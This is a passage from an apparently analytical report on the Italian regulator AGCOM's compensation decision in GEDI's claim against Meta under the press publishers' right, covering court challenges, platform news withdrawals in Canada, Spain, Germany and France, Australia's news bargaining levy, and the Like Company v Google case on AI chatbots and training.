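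Meta complained that this left no time for a real negotiation, and asked AGCOM to close the case or at least pause it for ninety days. AGCOM replied that the statute and the regulation set the deadlines, and that the parties could keep talking during the procedure. It later observed that its pauses had given them more than ninety days. AGCOM believed the talks failed because the two sides were too far apart.

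Meta also objected that the applicant, GEDI Gruppo Editoriale, was a holding company that published nothing itself. AGCOM accepted the application because GEDI controlled the group's publishers and had conducted the negotiation. Part of AGCOM's reasoning was that the procedure was voluntary and its outcome non-binding, so a court that can order payment may examine more strictly who owns the rights.

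The table compares the two sides' positions with the calculation AGCOM eventually made.

| | GEDI | Meta | AGCOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2022, later also 2021 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Services | Facebook and Instagram | Facebook | Facebook |
| Posts that count | Publishers' own posts and users' shares | Users' link previews, unless they are very short extracts | Publishers' posts that Facebook shows in users' feeds |
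| Starting revenue | Estimate from Meta's worldwide accounts | Revenue of the Italian Facebook feed, which Meta did not disclose | Meta's online advertising revenue in Italy |
| Rate | 70% | Below 10% | 62% |
| Amount | Redacted | Redacted | Redacted |

GEDI lost its claim for 2021 because the offer attached to its application mentioned only 2022. AGCOM thought the claim could in principle have covered both years, but GEDI did not add 2021 until August 2024, which was too late. Other publishers can avoid this mistake by including every year they are claiming for in the offer.

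### Which publications and services counted

Article 43-bis protects publications made up mainly of written journalism. Meta argued that this excluded GEDI's radio stations and several special-interest titles. AGCOM sided with GEDI on the special-interest titles, because the law covers magazines of specific as well as general interest. It counted the radio stations at one third, because it estimated that one third of their output was mainly text.

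AGCOM left all of Instagram out of the calculation because of the same definition. It found that Meta earns money from news there too, but most of GEDI's Instagram posts were a picture or video with a caption, and AGCOM could not determine how many were mainly text. Publishers that move their journalism into short videos may therefore have less content they can claim payment for.

The dispute over Facebook was about link previews. Meta accepted that generating a preview with text and an image could amount to reproducing an article or communicating it to the public, but said most previews were very short extracts. GEDI responded by citing Meta's own advice to publishers to write accurate and informative headlines and descriptions so that people can decide whether a post is worth their time.

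AGCOM agreed with GEDI. It held that a preview with a headline, an image and a short description can give an average user enough information that they don't need to read the article. As evidence, it cited surveys of how Italians get their news. In 2024, 19.8 per cent looked for news online through social networks and only 7.6 per cent through news publishers' own sites. Large Italian publishers received no more than 5 per cent of their web traffic from Facebook.

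These figures suggest that many people get their news on social networks without visiting a newspaper's site. They do not establish that GEDI's previews replaced its articles, because some users may have had no interest in the full story, and Facebook had reduced the amount of news it showed. AGCOM says the statute requires a case-by-case assessment, yet it reached one conclusion for the previews as a group. A court might want to examine a sample of the previews.

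### GEDI's own posts and users' shares

Meta said that publishers choose what to post on their Facebook pages and license the use of that content by accepting the terms of service. It also cited the Court of Justice's 2021 ruling about YouTube to argue that a service does not communicate uploads to the public merely by automatically indexing and recommending them. According to Meta, users and publishers decide how widely a post spreads.

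AGCOM reasoned that Meta owes nothing when GEDI puts an article on its own page, because GEDI is using its own work. But when Facebook's recommendation system then places the post in other people's feeds, AGCOM considered that Meta is reusing it. Because Meta alone designs and updates the system and knows how it works, AGCOM held Meta responsible for the results even though software produces them.

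AGCOM gave little weight to the terms of service because Meta alone had written them. It added that if accepting them meant giving up compensation, Article 15 would no longer apply to social networks. That is an exaggeration, since the right would still cover articles that Facebook users had shared and the publisher had not posted, which is the category Meta's offer addressed.

AGCOM held that the exemption for private and non-commercial sharing protects the user who shares an article but does not settle whether Meta uses it. Link previews posted by users could therefore count as use by Meta. But AGCOM had no reliable figures for these previews, so as a precaution it assumed that users' posts contained only material the publishers' right does not cover, and gave them no value in the calculation.

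AGCOM's figure therefore comes entirely from posts that publishers made themselves, while Meta's offer covered only links posted by others.

This makes AGCOM's figure vulnerable in court. Szpunar's opinion, delivered on the day AGCOM adopted its decision, takes the opposite view of such posts. If a court agreed with him, the revenue AGCOM attributed to GEDI would fall to zero. GEDI could still claim for users' posts, but someone would have to calculate their value from the beginning.

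### Why AGCOM rejected both offers

GEDI had worked from public sources because Meta had not given it the revenue data. Its estimate of Meta's European revenue included Russia and Turkey. GEDI took the share that came from news to be 16 per cent, a figure from a 2019 American study of Google searches. It also relied on its share of the whole online news market and claimed the maximum rate without explaining how much each criterion contributed.

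AGCOM also faulted GEDI for ignoring the revenue it earned from readers whom Facebook sent to its sites. But GEDI had subtracted that revenue in its revised calculation of August 2024, so the criticism seems to concern only the original offer.

Meta's offer failed mainly because AGCOM could not check it. The calculation started from the Facebook feed's advertising revenue in Italy, which Meta would not disclose. The Lazio court annulled AGCOM's request for the figure, so Meta was entitled to withhold it, but this meant nobody else could verify the offer. The offer also did not account for several of the statutory criteria, including the number of journalists.

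AGCOM then made its own calculation, starting from Meta's 2022 online advertising revenue in Italy, €1,471,360,000, which it had established in its annual valuation of the Italian media industry. It used the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram to work out Facebook's share, then narrowed that to news, to publishers' posts and finally to GEDI.

The rate was 62 per cent. GEDI's scores matched those of the large publisher described earlier. GEDI had 26.4 million average monthly users, more than a hundred journalists and a title dating from 1664. Meta received the full discount for following codes of conduct but none for investment, because it had told AGCOM that it had not invested in technology to help show news on its services.

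### What the public version leaves out

AGCOM published the decision but redacted both offers, the amount it set and almost every figure in the calculation from Meta's Italian revenue to that amount. Meta had asked AGCOM to treat the amount as strictly confidential.

The published figures give a rough idea of how much GEDI demanded. Sixteen per cent of Meta's €1.47 billion in revenue is about €235 million for news. GEDI initially estimated its market share at 29 per cent, which reduces that to about €68 million, and applying the 70 per cent rate leaves about €48 million. The actual demand was different because GEDI estimated Meta's revenue in another way. AGCOM's figure can't be approximated like this because the percentages it used are hidden.

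The redactions also limit the decision's influence on other negotiations. Another newspaper can copy AGCOM's method and its reasoning on previews and recommended posts, but it cannot cite the value of GEDI's articles to ask Meta for a proportionate sum.

### Why the case took 22 months

The main causes of delay overlapped:

| Period | What held up the case |
|---|---|
| September to November 2023 | AGCOM notified Meta by international post, Meta inspected GEDI's documents, and AGCOM asked GEDI for data |
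| November 2023 to January 2024 | Both companies asked for a pause to continue negotiating |
| December 2023 to March 2024 | The Lazio court suspended the AGCOM regulation |
| April to June 2024 | Meta challenged AGCOM's first request for data |
| July and August 2024 | AGCOM waited for replies from both companies |
| August to November 2024 | The companies argued over access to each other's documents, then met twice without agreeing |
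| December 2024 to July 2025 | AGCOM prepared its decision |

Meta caused much of the delay. It repeatedly asked AGCOM to suspend the case, and in addition to challenging the regulation, it brought three court actions over the data requests and the methodology. But GEDI was slow too. AGCOM asked GEDI in October 2023 how much it earned from readers who came from Meta's services, and sent a reminder in July 2024. GEDI answered in August 2024, on the same day Meta replied to AGCOM's revised request.

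Neither company had much part in the final stage. The last exchange AGCOM records took place on 4 December 2024, seven months before the decision. The statute's sixty-day period looks unrealistic for a first claim of this kind, because AGCOM had to decide what counted as use and build an estimate from outside data. Later cases could go faster if the parties accept the same method.

### Other claims and agreements

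Others also used the procedure. According to the Consiglio di Stato, AGCOM had received eight applications by early 2024, four against media-monitoring and press-review companies and four against other online services. GEDI's claim over LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, also led to an AGCOM decision in 2025.

Some publishers reached terms without a decision. Meta told the Council of State that it had already made agreements based on Article 15 and Article 43-bis. The court's summary of Meta's argument does not name the publishers or give the sums, so these deals are not much use as a guide to price. They do indicate that Meta objected more to the Italian procedure than to paying for news at all.

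### The suspension of the regulation

While GEDI's claim was before AGCOM, Meta was asking the Lazio court to strike down the regulation on which the claim depended. On 12 December 2023, the court rejected Meta's arguments that only Irish rules should apply to a company established in Ireland, and that Italy should have notified the European Commission of its rules in advance. It also referred questions to the EU Court of Justice and suspended the regulation until that court had answered.

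Because the regulation was a general measure, AGCOM concluded that the suspension applied to everyone, not only to Meta, and it paused the time limit in GEDI's case.

AGCOM appealed to the Council of State, arguing that the Lazio court had referred only vaguely to urgent needs and had not identified any serious and irreparable harm to Meta. It said that a financial loss does not normally justify a suspension, especially not for a company of Meta's size. It also argued that the suspension would deprive publishers of the procedure that made their right effective.

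Meta replied that the regulation threatened its fundamental rights as well as its finances. It added that the suspension did not harm publishers, since they kept the exclusive right itself.

AGCOM's claim that its figures bind nobody partly supported both sides. If Meta could ignore the figure, the regulation harmed Meta little, but publishers also lost less when the procedure stopped. AGCOM's stronger point was that one company's objection had closed the procedure to every publisher in the country, including those with claims against other services.

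On 11 March 2024 the Council of State lifted the suspension. In a passage that AGCOM quotes, the judges said Meta's interest was mainly economic and that waiting for the Court of Justice would not put it at sufficient risk. They did not decide whether the regulation was lawful. AGCOM resumed GEDI's case two weeks later and refused Meta's request to wait for the Court of Justice.

### The dispute over data

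Meta had more success challenging AGCOM's April 2024 request for data, which covered its total Italian revenue, its revenue from each service, and details of its contracts with other publishers in Italy and Europe. In May the Lazio court refused to suspend the request, but in June the Council of State suspended it while allowing the rest of the procedure to continue. The Lazio court annulled the request in October, finding that AGCOM had asked for more than the procedure required and for data not strictly relevant to the criteria.

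By then AGCOM had sent a narrower request. Meta answered it but took AGCOM to court again, objecting among other things to sharing even anonymous data about other publishers. That challenge was still pending when AGCOM decided the case.

These rulings limited what AGCOM could learn, but it could still name an amount. Where Meta's data were missing, AGCOM used its own surveys and audience measurements from the research company Comscore. A platform that withholds information therefore takes a risk, because an outside estimate may be less favourable to it than the real figure. The publisher faces a similar risk. In GEDI's case, the lack of data led AGCOM to give users' posts no value.

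### The October 2026 judgment

After the Court of Justice answered its questions, the Lazio court dismissed Meta's challenge to the regulation. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported the outcome on 9 October 2026, citing a statement by FIEG, which had taken part in the case against Meta. The report does not cover how the judges assessed each of the Court of Justice's three conditions, but some of their conclusions can be inferred from the result.

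The court accepted that publishers can still refuse a licence or grant one free, and it also had to find that platforms pay only for use. The formula supports that finding because it starts from the revenue that use generates. A court hearing GEDI's claim would still have to decide whether a recommended post counts as use.

The third condition was proportionality. The court's 2024 ruling had shown that platforms could get an excessive demand for data annulled without invalidating the whole system. This supports regarding the general duty to supply data as proportionate, whether or not the judges relied on that argument.

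The court also found the rules compatible with the Italian constitution. Meta had asked it, as a fallback, to refer the matter to the Constitutional Court.

Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported that Massimiliano Capitanio, an AGCOM commissioner, welcomed the judgment as confirmation that journalists' work deserves payment. The compensation goes to publishers, which owe the articles' authors an appropriate share under Article 15.

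The Council of State hears appeals from the Lazio court. Meta had already appealed there in 2024 against the rejection of its arguments about Irish rules and advance notification, and the judges separated that appeal from the dispute over the suspension so that it could follow the slower, ordinary procedure. If the Council of State annulled the regulation, GEDI would lose the legal basis for AGCOM's figure, but it would keep its exclusive right under Article 43-bis and could still ask a civil court to set a price for Facebook's use of its articles.

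## What happens if the platform stops showing news

Article 15 would not prevent Meta from removing Italian news from Facebook. If Meta did so, it would have nothing further to pay for. Its duties to negotiate and supply data would also end, because they depend on Meta using the news.

Removing news from Facebook would not cancel claims for past use. GEDI's claim concerns 2022, so a court could still award it damages for that year.

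A withdrawal during negotiations would be harder to defend than a permanent one, because the Italian rule on visibility in search results is meant to prevent pressure on publishers. Hiding one newspaper during the talks and restoring it once the price drops is that kind of pressure, whereas a platform that permanently stops showing news can say that it no longer needs a licence. The Court did not distinguish between these cases.

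Meta has blocked news in Canada since 2023, and The Next Web asked after the May judgment whether it would do the same in Italy. Meta told the site only that it was reviewing the judgment, and it did not announce a withdrawal in its other comments on the ruling.

### Ways to stop using news

Canada's Online News Act covers links to news as well as copies of it, so Meta had to block both to avoid being subject to it. Article 15 does not cover links, which gives Meta less drastic options in Italy.

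| What Meta changes on Facebook | Effect on a publisher's claim |
|---|---|
| Blocks links, previews and copied text | No use, so no new claim |
| Keeps bare links but removes headlines, photos and text | No claim for the links |
| Leaves users' posts but stops recommending articles | Avoids Szpunar's argument about algorithms; previews remain in dispute |
| Shows previews only for publishers that license them free | No payment, because those publishers have given permission |

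Publishers may still have some claims if Meta doesn't remove all news from its platforms. Canadians kept posting screenshots of articles after Meta blocked news links. In Italy, a screenshot could reproduce enough of an article to need permission, and if Facebook's algorithms recommended the screenshot to strangers, the publisher could argue that Meta had used the article.

### Substitution and expansion

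Removing news would reverse both effects that Szpunar describes. A publisher would regain the readers it had lost to substitution and lose those it had gained through expansion, so the net effect on its readership would depend on which group was larger.

Suppose 150 people a day read Facebook's previews of a national newspaper's articles instead of visiting its site, while the previews bring in 100 people who would not otherwise visit. If Facebook removes the previews, the newspaper gains 50 visits a day. A local paper that loses only 20 visits a day to previews and gains 100 from them would have 80 fewer visits a day without them.

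According to AdNews' *Meta argues the NBI will leave Australian journalism dependent on its revenue* (2026), Meta said that publishers share articles on its services free of charge because they gain referral traffic, a larger audience and advertising revenue that they keep in full. This fairly describes how the platform can expand a publisher's audience, but it leaves out the readers who never click through to the articles.

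Platforms can credibly threaten to stop showing news because they need publishers less than publishers need them, and AGCOM's formula does not remove this imbalance. In the first worked example above, the platform had €10 million in attributed revenue and owed the publisher €3.72 million. Without the articles, the platform might still keep €9 million of that revenue if people scrolled on to other posts and saw other advertisements. Dropping the newspaper would then cost it €1 million and save it €3.72 million. The newspaper would lose the payment and up to €4 million that it earned from readers the platform sent.

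A price that looks fair under the formula can therefore be so high that the platform would earn more if it stopped showing news. How often that would happen depends on how easily other content replaces news.

### Canada since 2023

Canada is the closest comparison because it involves the same company and services. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, followed Canadian news outlets' accounts on several social networks and surveyed the public. In *Old News, New Reality* (2024), it reported that after a year the outlets had lost 85 per cent of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram.

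A fall of that size was almost inevitable once Canadians could no longer see the posts. Total engagement across all networks is more informative. It had fallen by 43 per cent, so the outlets had not made up the loss on other networks. About 30 per cent of the local outlets once active on social media had become inactive. The group estimated that Canadians were seeing 11 million fewer news posts a day on the two services.

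Large outlets coped better. In an earlier paper, the same researchers found that national outlets had relied less on Facebook for visibility, while hundreds of local outlets had left it entirely.

These figures measure activity on social networks, not visits to news sites or income. The study also had no comparable country without a ban as a control. It is good evidence that Italian publishers, particularly local ones, would lose visibility, but it cannot be used to estimate how much money they would lose.

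Meta seems to have lost little at first by blocking news in Canada. In August 2023, Reuters published estimates from the analytics company Similarweb showing little change in how many Canadians used Facebook each day or how long they spent there. The estimates covered only the first weeks of the ban, and people might leave gradually. But Meta has kept the ban for over three years, which suggests that it finds any losses acceptable.

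The ban may soon end on Meta's terms. MobileSyrup's *Meta says news 'very likely' to return to its platforms in Canada* (2026) reported the company's optimism on 5 November. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, quotes Rachel Curran, Meta's director of public policy in Canada, as hoping to restore news by the end of the year through a Canada-US trade agreement. Heer doubts that Meta would restore news if it had to pay for links, and expects the government to rewrite or repeal the law.

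Marc Miller, the Canadian culture minister, would not discuss any negotiations, according to Global News' *Talks with Meta ‘confidential’ following reports of possible deal, Miller says*. The reported terms come from an anonymous source. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026), Meta would restore news from mainstream outlets and receive an exemption from the law without paying anything under it. Meta would also resume seeking deals with publishers of its choice to license articles for its AI products.

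The ban was still in force on 21 November. Paul Deegan of the publishers' association News Media Canada told the blog he was confident the deal was only a rumour. A parliamentary committee has recommended that Canada uphold the law in trade negotiations.

Google also has an exemption from the Canadian law, but it pays C$100 million a year for it under a five-year agreement that expires in 2029. If the rumoured terms are accurate, Meta, which stopped showing news, will have obtained a better deal than Google, and other platforms will surely notice.

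MediaPolicy.ca also accuses Meta of applying the ban unevenly by letting minor outlets post stories from the Canadian Press news agency every day while blocking established publishers. It says a complaint about this had been before the Canadian regulator for 290 days. An Italian publisher could use similar evidence to show that Meta was still using news.

### Google in Spain, Germany and the 2024 test

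Google closed Google News in Spain in December 2014 because a law passed that year gave publishers a right to payment that they could not waive. It brought the service back in 2022, after Spain changed its law to let publishers make their own agreements. Google's main search engine listed Spanish newspapers throughout, so researchers could observe only the loss of a news aggregator, not of Google as a whole.

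Athey, Mobius and Pál (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, compared the browsing of Google News users with that of similar non-users. After the closure, the users' total news reading fell by about 20 per cent and their page views on publishers' sites fell by about 10 per cent. Small publishers bore most of this loss, while large ones saw no significant change in overall traffic.

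In *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, Calzada and Gil (2020) found that visits to the outlets themselves fell by between 8 and 14 per cent, with greater losses for outlets that started with fewer visitors. Advertising revenue also fell. The two studies used different kinds of data, but both support Szpunar's view that smaller publishers benefit more from expansion.

Google News existed to send people to articles, however, so a reader who loses it knows what is missing and can look for news elsewhere. People open Facebook for many reasons and may come across news by chance, so they might not notice if the news disappeared.

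In 2013 Germany gave publishers a right over all but the smallest extracts of their articles. Google asked publishers to let it use snippets for free and said it would show only headlines for those that refused. Most gave in. The publishing group Axel Springer refused for four of its sites in October 2014, then granted a free licence after two weeks. It reported that visits from Google's search results had fallen by almost 40 per cent and visits from Google News by almost 80 per cent.

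The company published these figures itself after a very short trial, but they are more believable because they embarrassed a publisher that had campaigned for the right. Calzada and Gil later estimated that total visits to Axel Springer's outlets fell by 8 per cent. That is compatible with the company's percentages, which counted only visits that came through Google.

The German case is relevant if Meta keeps links but removes previews, because the links to Axel Springer's articles remained. But people using a search engine are already looking for something, so they have much more reason to click on a plain search result than on a bare web address in their Facebook feed.

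In a test that began in November 2024 and lasted about two and a half months, Google removed articles by EU press publishers from the results shown to 1 per cent of users in eight countries, including Italy. Google reported in 2025 that use of Google had fallen by 0.8 per cent and that advertising revenue from search had not measurably changed.

This was the strongest design of the three because Google could compare randomly selected users with everyone else over the same period. It also removed all the publishers at once, which avoids the problem of readers switching between newspapers. But Google designed the test while negotiating with publishers, and a few weeks is too short to show whether people lose the habit of using a search engine that never finds news.

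The result also applies only partly to Facebook. Few advertisers pay to appear beside searches for news, so losing those searches would cost Google little. Facebook sells advertising throughout its feed and earns less when people spend less time there. Meta would need to run its own test, and under AGCOM's rules it could offer the results as evidence for a lower payment.

### Large and local publishers in Italy

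If Meta removed news, a large Italian title would lose at most about 5 per cent of its visits, based on AGCOM's figures, and some of those visitors would probably go straight to its site instead. Axel Springer faced a much larger risk with Google.

A large publisher can also claim more compensation, because it earns little from readers whom Facebook sends and AGCOM's formula therefore deducts little. The publishers with the most valuable claims may be those best able to survive if Facebook stopped showing news.

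The Spanish and Canadian evidence suggests that a local news site would lose more readers, relative to its size, than a national title. The payment formula may also give it nothing, in which case it could lose readers because of a dispute over payments it would never have received.

A local news site could try to protect itself by giving Facebook a free licence, which the Court's first condition allows. That would not help if Meta blocked all news, as it did in Canada. If Meta removed only the publishers that charge, the local site would stay visible, but its free licence would make it easier for Meta to carry out its threat to remove larger publishers.

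### Competition law

France has shown that a competition authority can stop a dominant platform from using this threat. When France implemented Article 15 in 2019, Google said it would show snippets and photos only for publishers that let it do so for free. Most publishers agreed, but publishers' associations and AFP then complained to the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence.

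In April 2020 the French competition authority found that Google had probably abused its dominant position. Google had about 90 per cent of the French search market, and data from 32 press titles showed that search engines supplied between 26 and 90 per cent of their sites' referral traffic. Publishers depended on that traffic, so they had little choice but to let Google use their content for free. The authority ordered Google to negotiate in good faith over payment and to keep displaying the articles in the meantime.

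The authority fined Google €500 million in 2021 for disobeying the order. It accepted Google's binding commitments in 2022, then fined the company another €250 million in 2024 for breaking some of them. According to The Next Web, the French approach led to Google's licensing agreements with AFP and *Le Monde*.

Publishers would find it harder to repeat this against Meta in Italy:

- **Dominance.** Facebook's share of large Italian publishers' traffic is far below the lowest figure in the French case. Meta may well dominate social networking, but the publishers would have to explain why losing such a small share of visits leaves them without a real choice.
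- **Abuse.** Google wanted to continue using the articles at a price of zero. A company that removes all news is not asking for anything free, and the Court of Justice has confirmed that it may decline to use press articles.

In 2015 the German competition authority, unlike the French one later, declined to act against Google for reducing the display of publishers that refused to grant it free licences. It considered that even a dominant company could have good reason to avoid legal claims, and that competition law did not oblige such a company to buy a licence. Legal uncertainty at the time helped Google. Platforms in Italy now know more clearly what they must pay for, but they can still argue that nobody has to buy a licence.

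Selective withdrawal would give an authority stronger evidence against Meta. If Meta blocked only the newspapers that had asked for money, or restored each one when it dropped its claim, the purpose would be fairly obvious. A nationwide ban is more expensive for Meta but easier to present as a business decision.

Italy's 1998 law on economic dependence might reach further, because it does not require dominance over a whole market. It prohibits a company from arbitrarily interrupting an existing business relationship. A local site that gets half its readers from Facebook could plausibly claim to depend on Meta, but a national newspaper that gets 5 per cent of its readers there would struggle to do so. Meta would also argue that it is not arbitrary to stop using content it does not want.

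### Australia's charge on platforms with or without news

Australia has tried to make it pointless for platforms to withdraw news. Its News Media Bargaining Code of 2021 allowed the government to designate platforms, which would then have to bargain with publishers. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week in February 2021, until the government agreed to amend the code. Meta then signed deals with publishers, but announced in 2024 that it would not renew them. The Daily Aus' *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy* quotes Meta's explanation that "people don't come to Facebook for news and political content".

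The code gave the Australian government no good way to respond to a platform that removed all news. The Treasury explained in a consultation paper that the code could apply only to platforms that carried news, so a platform without any would have nothing to negotiate over. The Treasury also warned that removing news would affect every publisher, including the many small ones that had no deals.

Parliament passed a replacement, the News Bargaining Incentive, on 20 August 2026. It took effect on 27 August and applies from the 2025–26 financial year, according to the Australian Taxation Office's *News bargaining incentive*. KPMG's *Australia* (2026) states that the charge covers companies with more than A$250 million in relevant Australian digital advertising revenue if they run a social network with over 5 million monthly users in the country or a search engine with over 10 million. Stan (2026),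 in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*, names the four services in scope and stresses that they must pay even if they carry no news.

The rate is 2.75 per cent of that advertising revenue. Stan gives 2.5 per cent, but the government raised the rate on the day of the vote, according to CCIA's *Australia’s Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026), a paper critical of the tax from an American technology industry association.

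A platform can reduce the charge by making deals with at least eight news groups. Each dollar it spends counts as A$1.50, or as A$2 if the recipient is a small or medium-sized business. No single group can account for more than a quarter of the charge.

A platform with A$1 billion in relevant revenue owes A$27.5 million if it makes no deals. It can cancel the whole charge by paying larger news groups about A$18.3 million, or smaller ones A$13.75 million. Because of the quarter limit, only about the first A$4.6 million it pays to any one large group counts that year. Four deals of that size could still cancel the whole charge, and the limit does not stop the platform from making the other four very small.

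These deals can also be payments that support the production of news, according to the law firm JWS's summary, *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026). Meta could therefore block all news on Facebook, fund reporting at eight Australian publishers and owe no charge.

If platforms choose to pay, the government distributes the money. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), 10 per cent is split equally between the news agency Australian Associated Press and grants for very small organisations. Registered news companies share the rest according to how many editorial staff they employ, with extra weight for smaller, regional and some other publishers.

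| | Italy | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a platform liable | It uses a publisher's articles | It has enough users and advertising revenue |
| If it removes all news | It owes nothing for the future | It still owes the charge |
| What reduces the payment | Revenue from readers it sends to the publisher | Deals with at least eight news groups |
| Who chooses the recipients | Any eligible publisher can claim | The platform chooses its deals; a formula divides the charge |

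The Australian charge removes most of the financial reward for withdrawing news, but platforms still decide which publishers get deals, which is why UTS says power "hasn't really shifted". In late August the platforms had not yet chosen between making deals and paying the charge. Under the filing deadline KPMG describes, the first returns are due by the end of December 2026.

Trade pressure is the other main threat to the charge. *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax* (Constantin, 2026) reported Meta's claim that an earlier draft violated Australia's free trade agreement with the United States. CCIA makes the same case against the final law, arguing that Australia discriminates against American companies and breaks a rule against tying a benefit, here a lower charge, to buying from local businesses. It wants US policymakers to prepare a response. Canada's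 experience suggests that such pressure can matter more than the details of a media law.

### Could an EU country copy Australia?

An EU country could not present the Australian charge as fair compensation under Article 15, because the charge applies even to a platform without news. Under the Court's second condition, states may not impose such a charge when they implement the publishers' right. This feature is CCIA's central complaint about the charge, while the Australian Government's *Support for Australian journalism passes parliament* presents it as closing a loophole.

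A government could instead try to keep the charge separate from copyright by taxing digital advertising and spending the proceeds on journalism. The Court did not consider such a tax. Italy introduced a tax on large companies' digital revenue in 2020 but did not earmark the proceeds for the press. Paying the money to publishers would raise questions under EU state aid rules, which limit subsidies to businesses.

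The Australian discount for deals would be harder to defend. *Australia passes law to levy tech giants* (Fahey) describes the charge as a tax-like incentive to bargain, not a direct order to pay a set price for news. A platform could argue that a tax it can avoid only by paying publishers has much the same effect as an order to pay them whether or not it uses their work. If the discount favoured national publishers, it might also conflict with EU free movement rules.

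A tax with no discount would avoid that objection, but publishers would then receive a public subsidy instead of a licence fee. Meta has warned that the Australian system will leave journalism dependent on a government-run subsidy. The warning serves Meta's interests, but newspapers that report on the government have reason to take it seriously.

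## Applying the ruling to AI training and AI answers

Commentators soon linked the May 2026 judgment to artificial intelligence. The Next Web reported that the European Publishers Council thought the ruling crucial because AI companies were increasingly using journalism. PPC Land suggested that the ruling could inform the design of payment schemes for AI. Rosati argued that the judgment undermines any proposal to let AI companies train on protected works in return for a compulsory payment.

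The Court interpreted a right over the online use of articles, in a dispute between Meta and AGCOM that involved no generative AI. It did not consider how developers train models or how chatbots answer questions. The ruling also does not bind US courts in cases such as *The New York Times*'s 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Those cases depend largely on fair use, a flexible defence that EU copyright law does not have.

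The ruling therefore affects AI only if AI companies do something that Article 15 reserves to publishers. A company can copy an article into a model's training data, or its chatbot can fetch the article later to answer a question. Article 15 fits the second use much better than the first.

### *Like Company v Google*

Both uses are now before the Court of Justice in a Hungarian case, C-250/25. Like Company runs several web portals, including balatonkornyeke.hu, a free, ad-funded site about Lake Balaton. It sued Google Ireland in the Budapest Regional Court over the chatbot Gemini, formerly called Bard. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Like Company alleges that Google trained Gemini's models on the company's articles, and that the chatbot reproduced them and made them available to the public between June 2023 and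 May 2024.

*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's main example. In July 2023 the Balaton site reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. A user later asked Gemini to summarise the article in Hungarian. The chatbot described a pool 25 metres long and 15 metres wide, and critics who feared for the environment, none of which was in the article.

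That example does not quite match the case as the Hungarian court first presented it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) describes the case as being about the display of text "partially identical" to the content of a publisher's website.

In two of its four questions, the Hungarian court asked whether AI training falls within the publisher's right to control reproduction, and whether the EU's exception for text and data mining allows it anyway. In the other two, it asked whether a chatbot's answers can reproduce an article or make it available to the public. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* records a hearing on 10 March 2026, at which Like Company also complained about Google Search and its AI summaries. A lawyer for the company told the judges, "We are deciding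 the future of quality journalism", according to Courthouse News.

Szpunar, who had also advised the Court in Meta's case, gave his opinion in this one on 3 November 2026. He advised the judges to answer only the questions about the chatbot's answers. He considered the training questions hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He still discussed training at length to help the Court. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) describes some of his views on training as provisional.

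Some academics shared this caution. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) called the publisher's complaint plausible but the reference "problematic", and urged the Court to be careful.

Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented the opinion as a defeat for Google. The opinion went against Google on the general test for chatbot answers, but favoured it on training and on the dolphin article. The judges were still deliberating in early December 2026.

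### How training copies an article

A developer's crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, downloads the article. The developer removes menus, advertisements and duplicates, and stores the remaining text in a dataset. Software then splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and loads them into a computer's memory in batches. The model predicts each token from those before it, and the software adjusts the model's numerical weights to improve the predictions.

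EU law counts even a temporary copy as a reproduction, so it is hard to argue that the download and the dataset are not reproductions. Whether the finished model is one is more debatable. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio and Guadamuz, 2026), an article that Google funded, argues that training itself is not reproduction because a model encodes statistical patterns and does not fix the protected text. The argument has some force for the model's weights, although models can sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word. It does not cover the copies that the developer has to make before training. Szpunar concluded that using protected works for training involves reproducing them.

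Article 15 also covers only online uses, so publishers cannot rely on it against AI training if training is not an online use. The distinction makes some sense, since a developer can train a model on a news article without showing it to anyone.

It can be challenged, however. The text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the 2019 directive lists the Article 15 right among those it limits. The legislature is unlikely to have included that right if it thought that mining never fell within it. Google could answer that mining is sometimes part of an online service, and that the exception exists for those cases.

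If Szpunar is right, Italy's system cannot apply to training, because Article 43-bis provides fair compensation only for online use. A company that used news articles only for training would owe nothing under that provision, however much it had copied.

The publisher might still own the copyright in the articles themselves, for example because its journalists transferred it. Copyright also covers offline use and lasts for seventy years after the author's death. Like Company made no copyright claim, which is one reason its case is poorly suited to settling the law on training.

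### The text and data mining exception

The text and data mining exception permits anyone, including for-profit companies, to copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis. It applies to both copyright and the publishers' right, and rightholders are not entitled to payment under it. The directive defines text and data mining as an automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as "patterns, trends and correlations". For example, a bank might use it to measure how often newspapers mention inflation.

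Critics object that a generative model can write texts that compete with the articles, while the bank ends up with information about them. But the definition is broad, and a model's weights record patterns in language. Szpunar advised that the exception generally covers training.

He also had to apply the three-step test, which limits exceptions to copyright throughout the EU. An exception may apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the rightholder. The second requirement is difficult here because selling training licences looks like a normal way to exploit an archive. Schrepel (2026) points out in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that Szpunar accepts that a market for these licences already exists and that free training would reduce what rightholders earn from it.

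The best answer to this objection is that rightholders can opt out, though its strength depends on how well the opt-out works. A newspaper that wants to sell training licences can withdraw its articles from the exception, and developers then need its permission again.

### What a publisher must do to keep a claim over training

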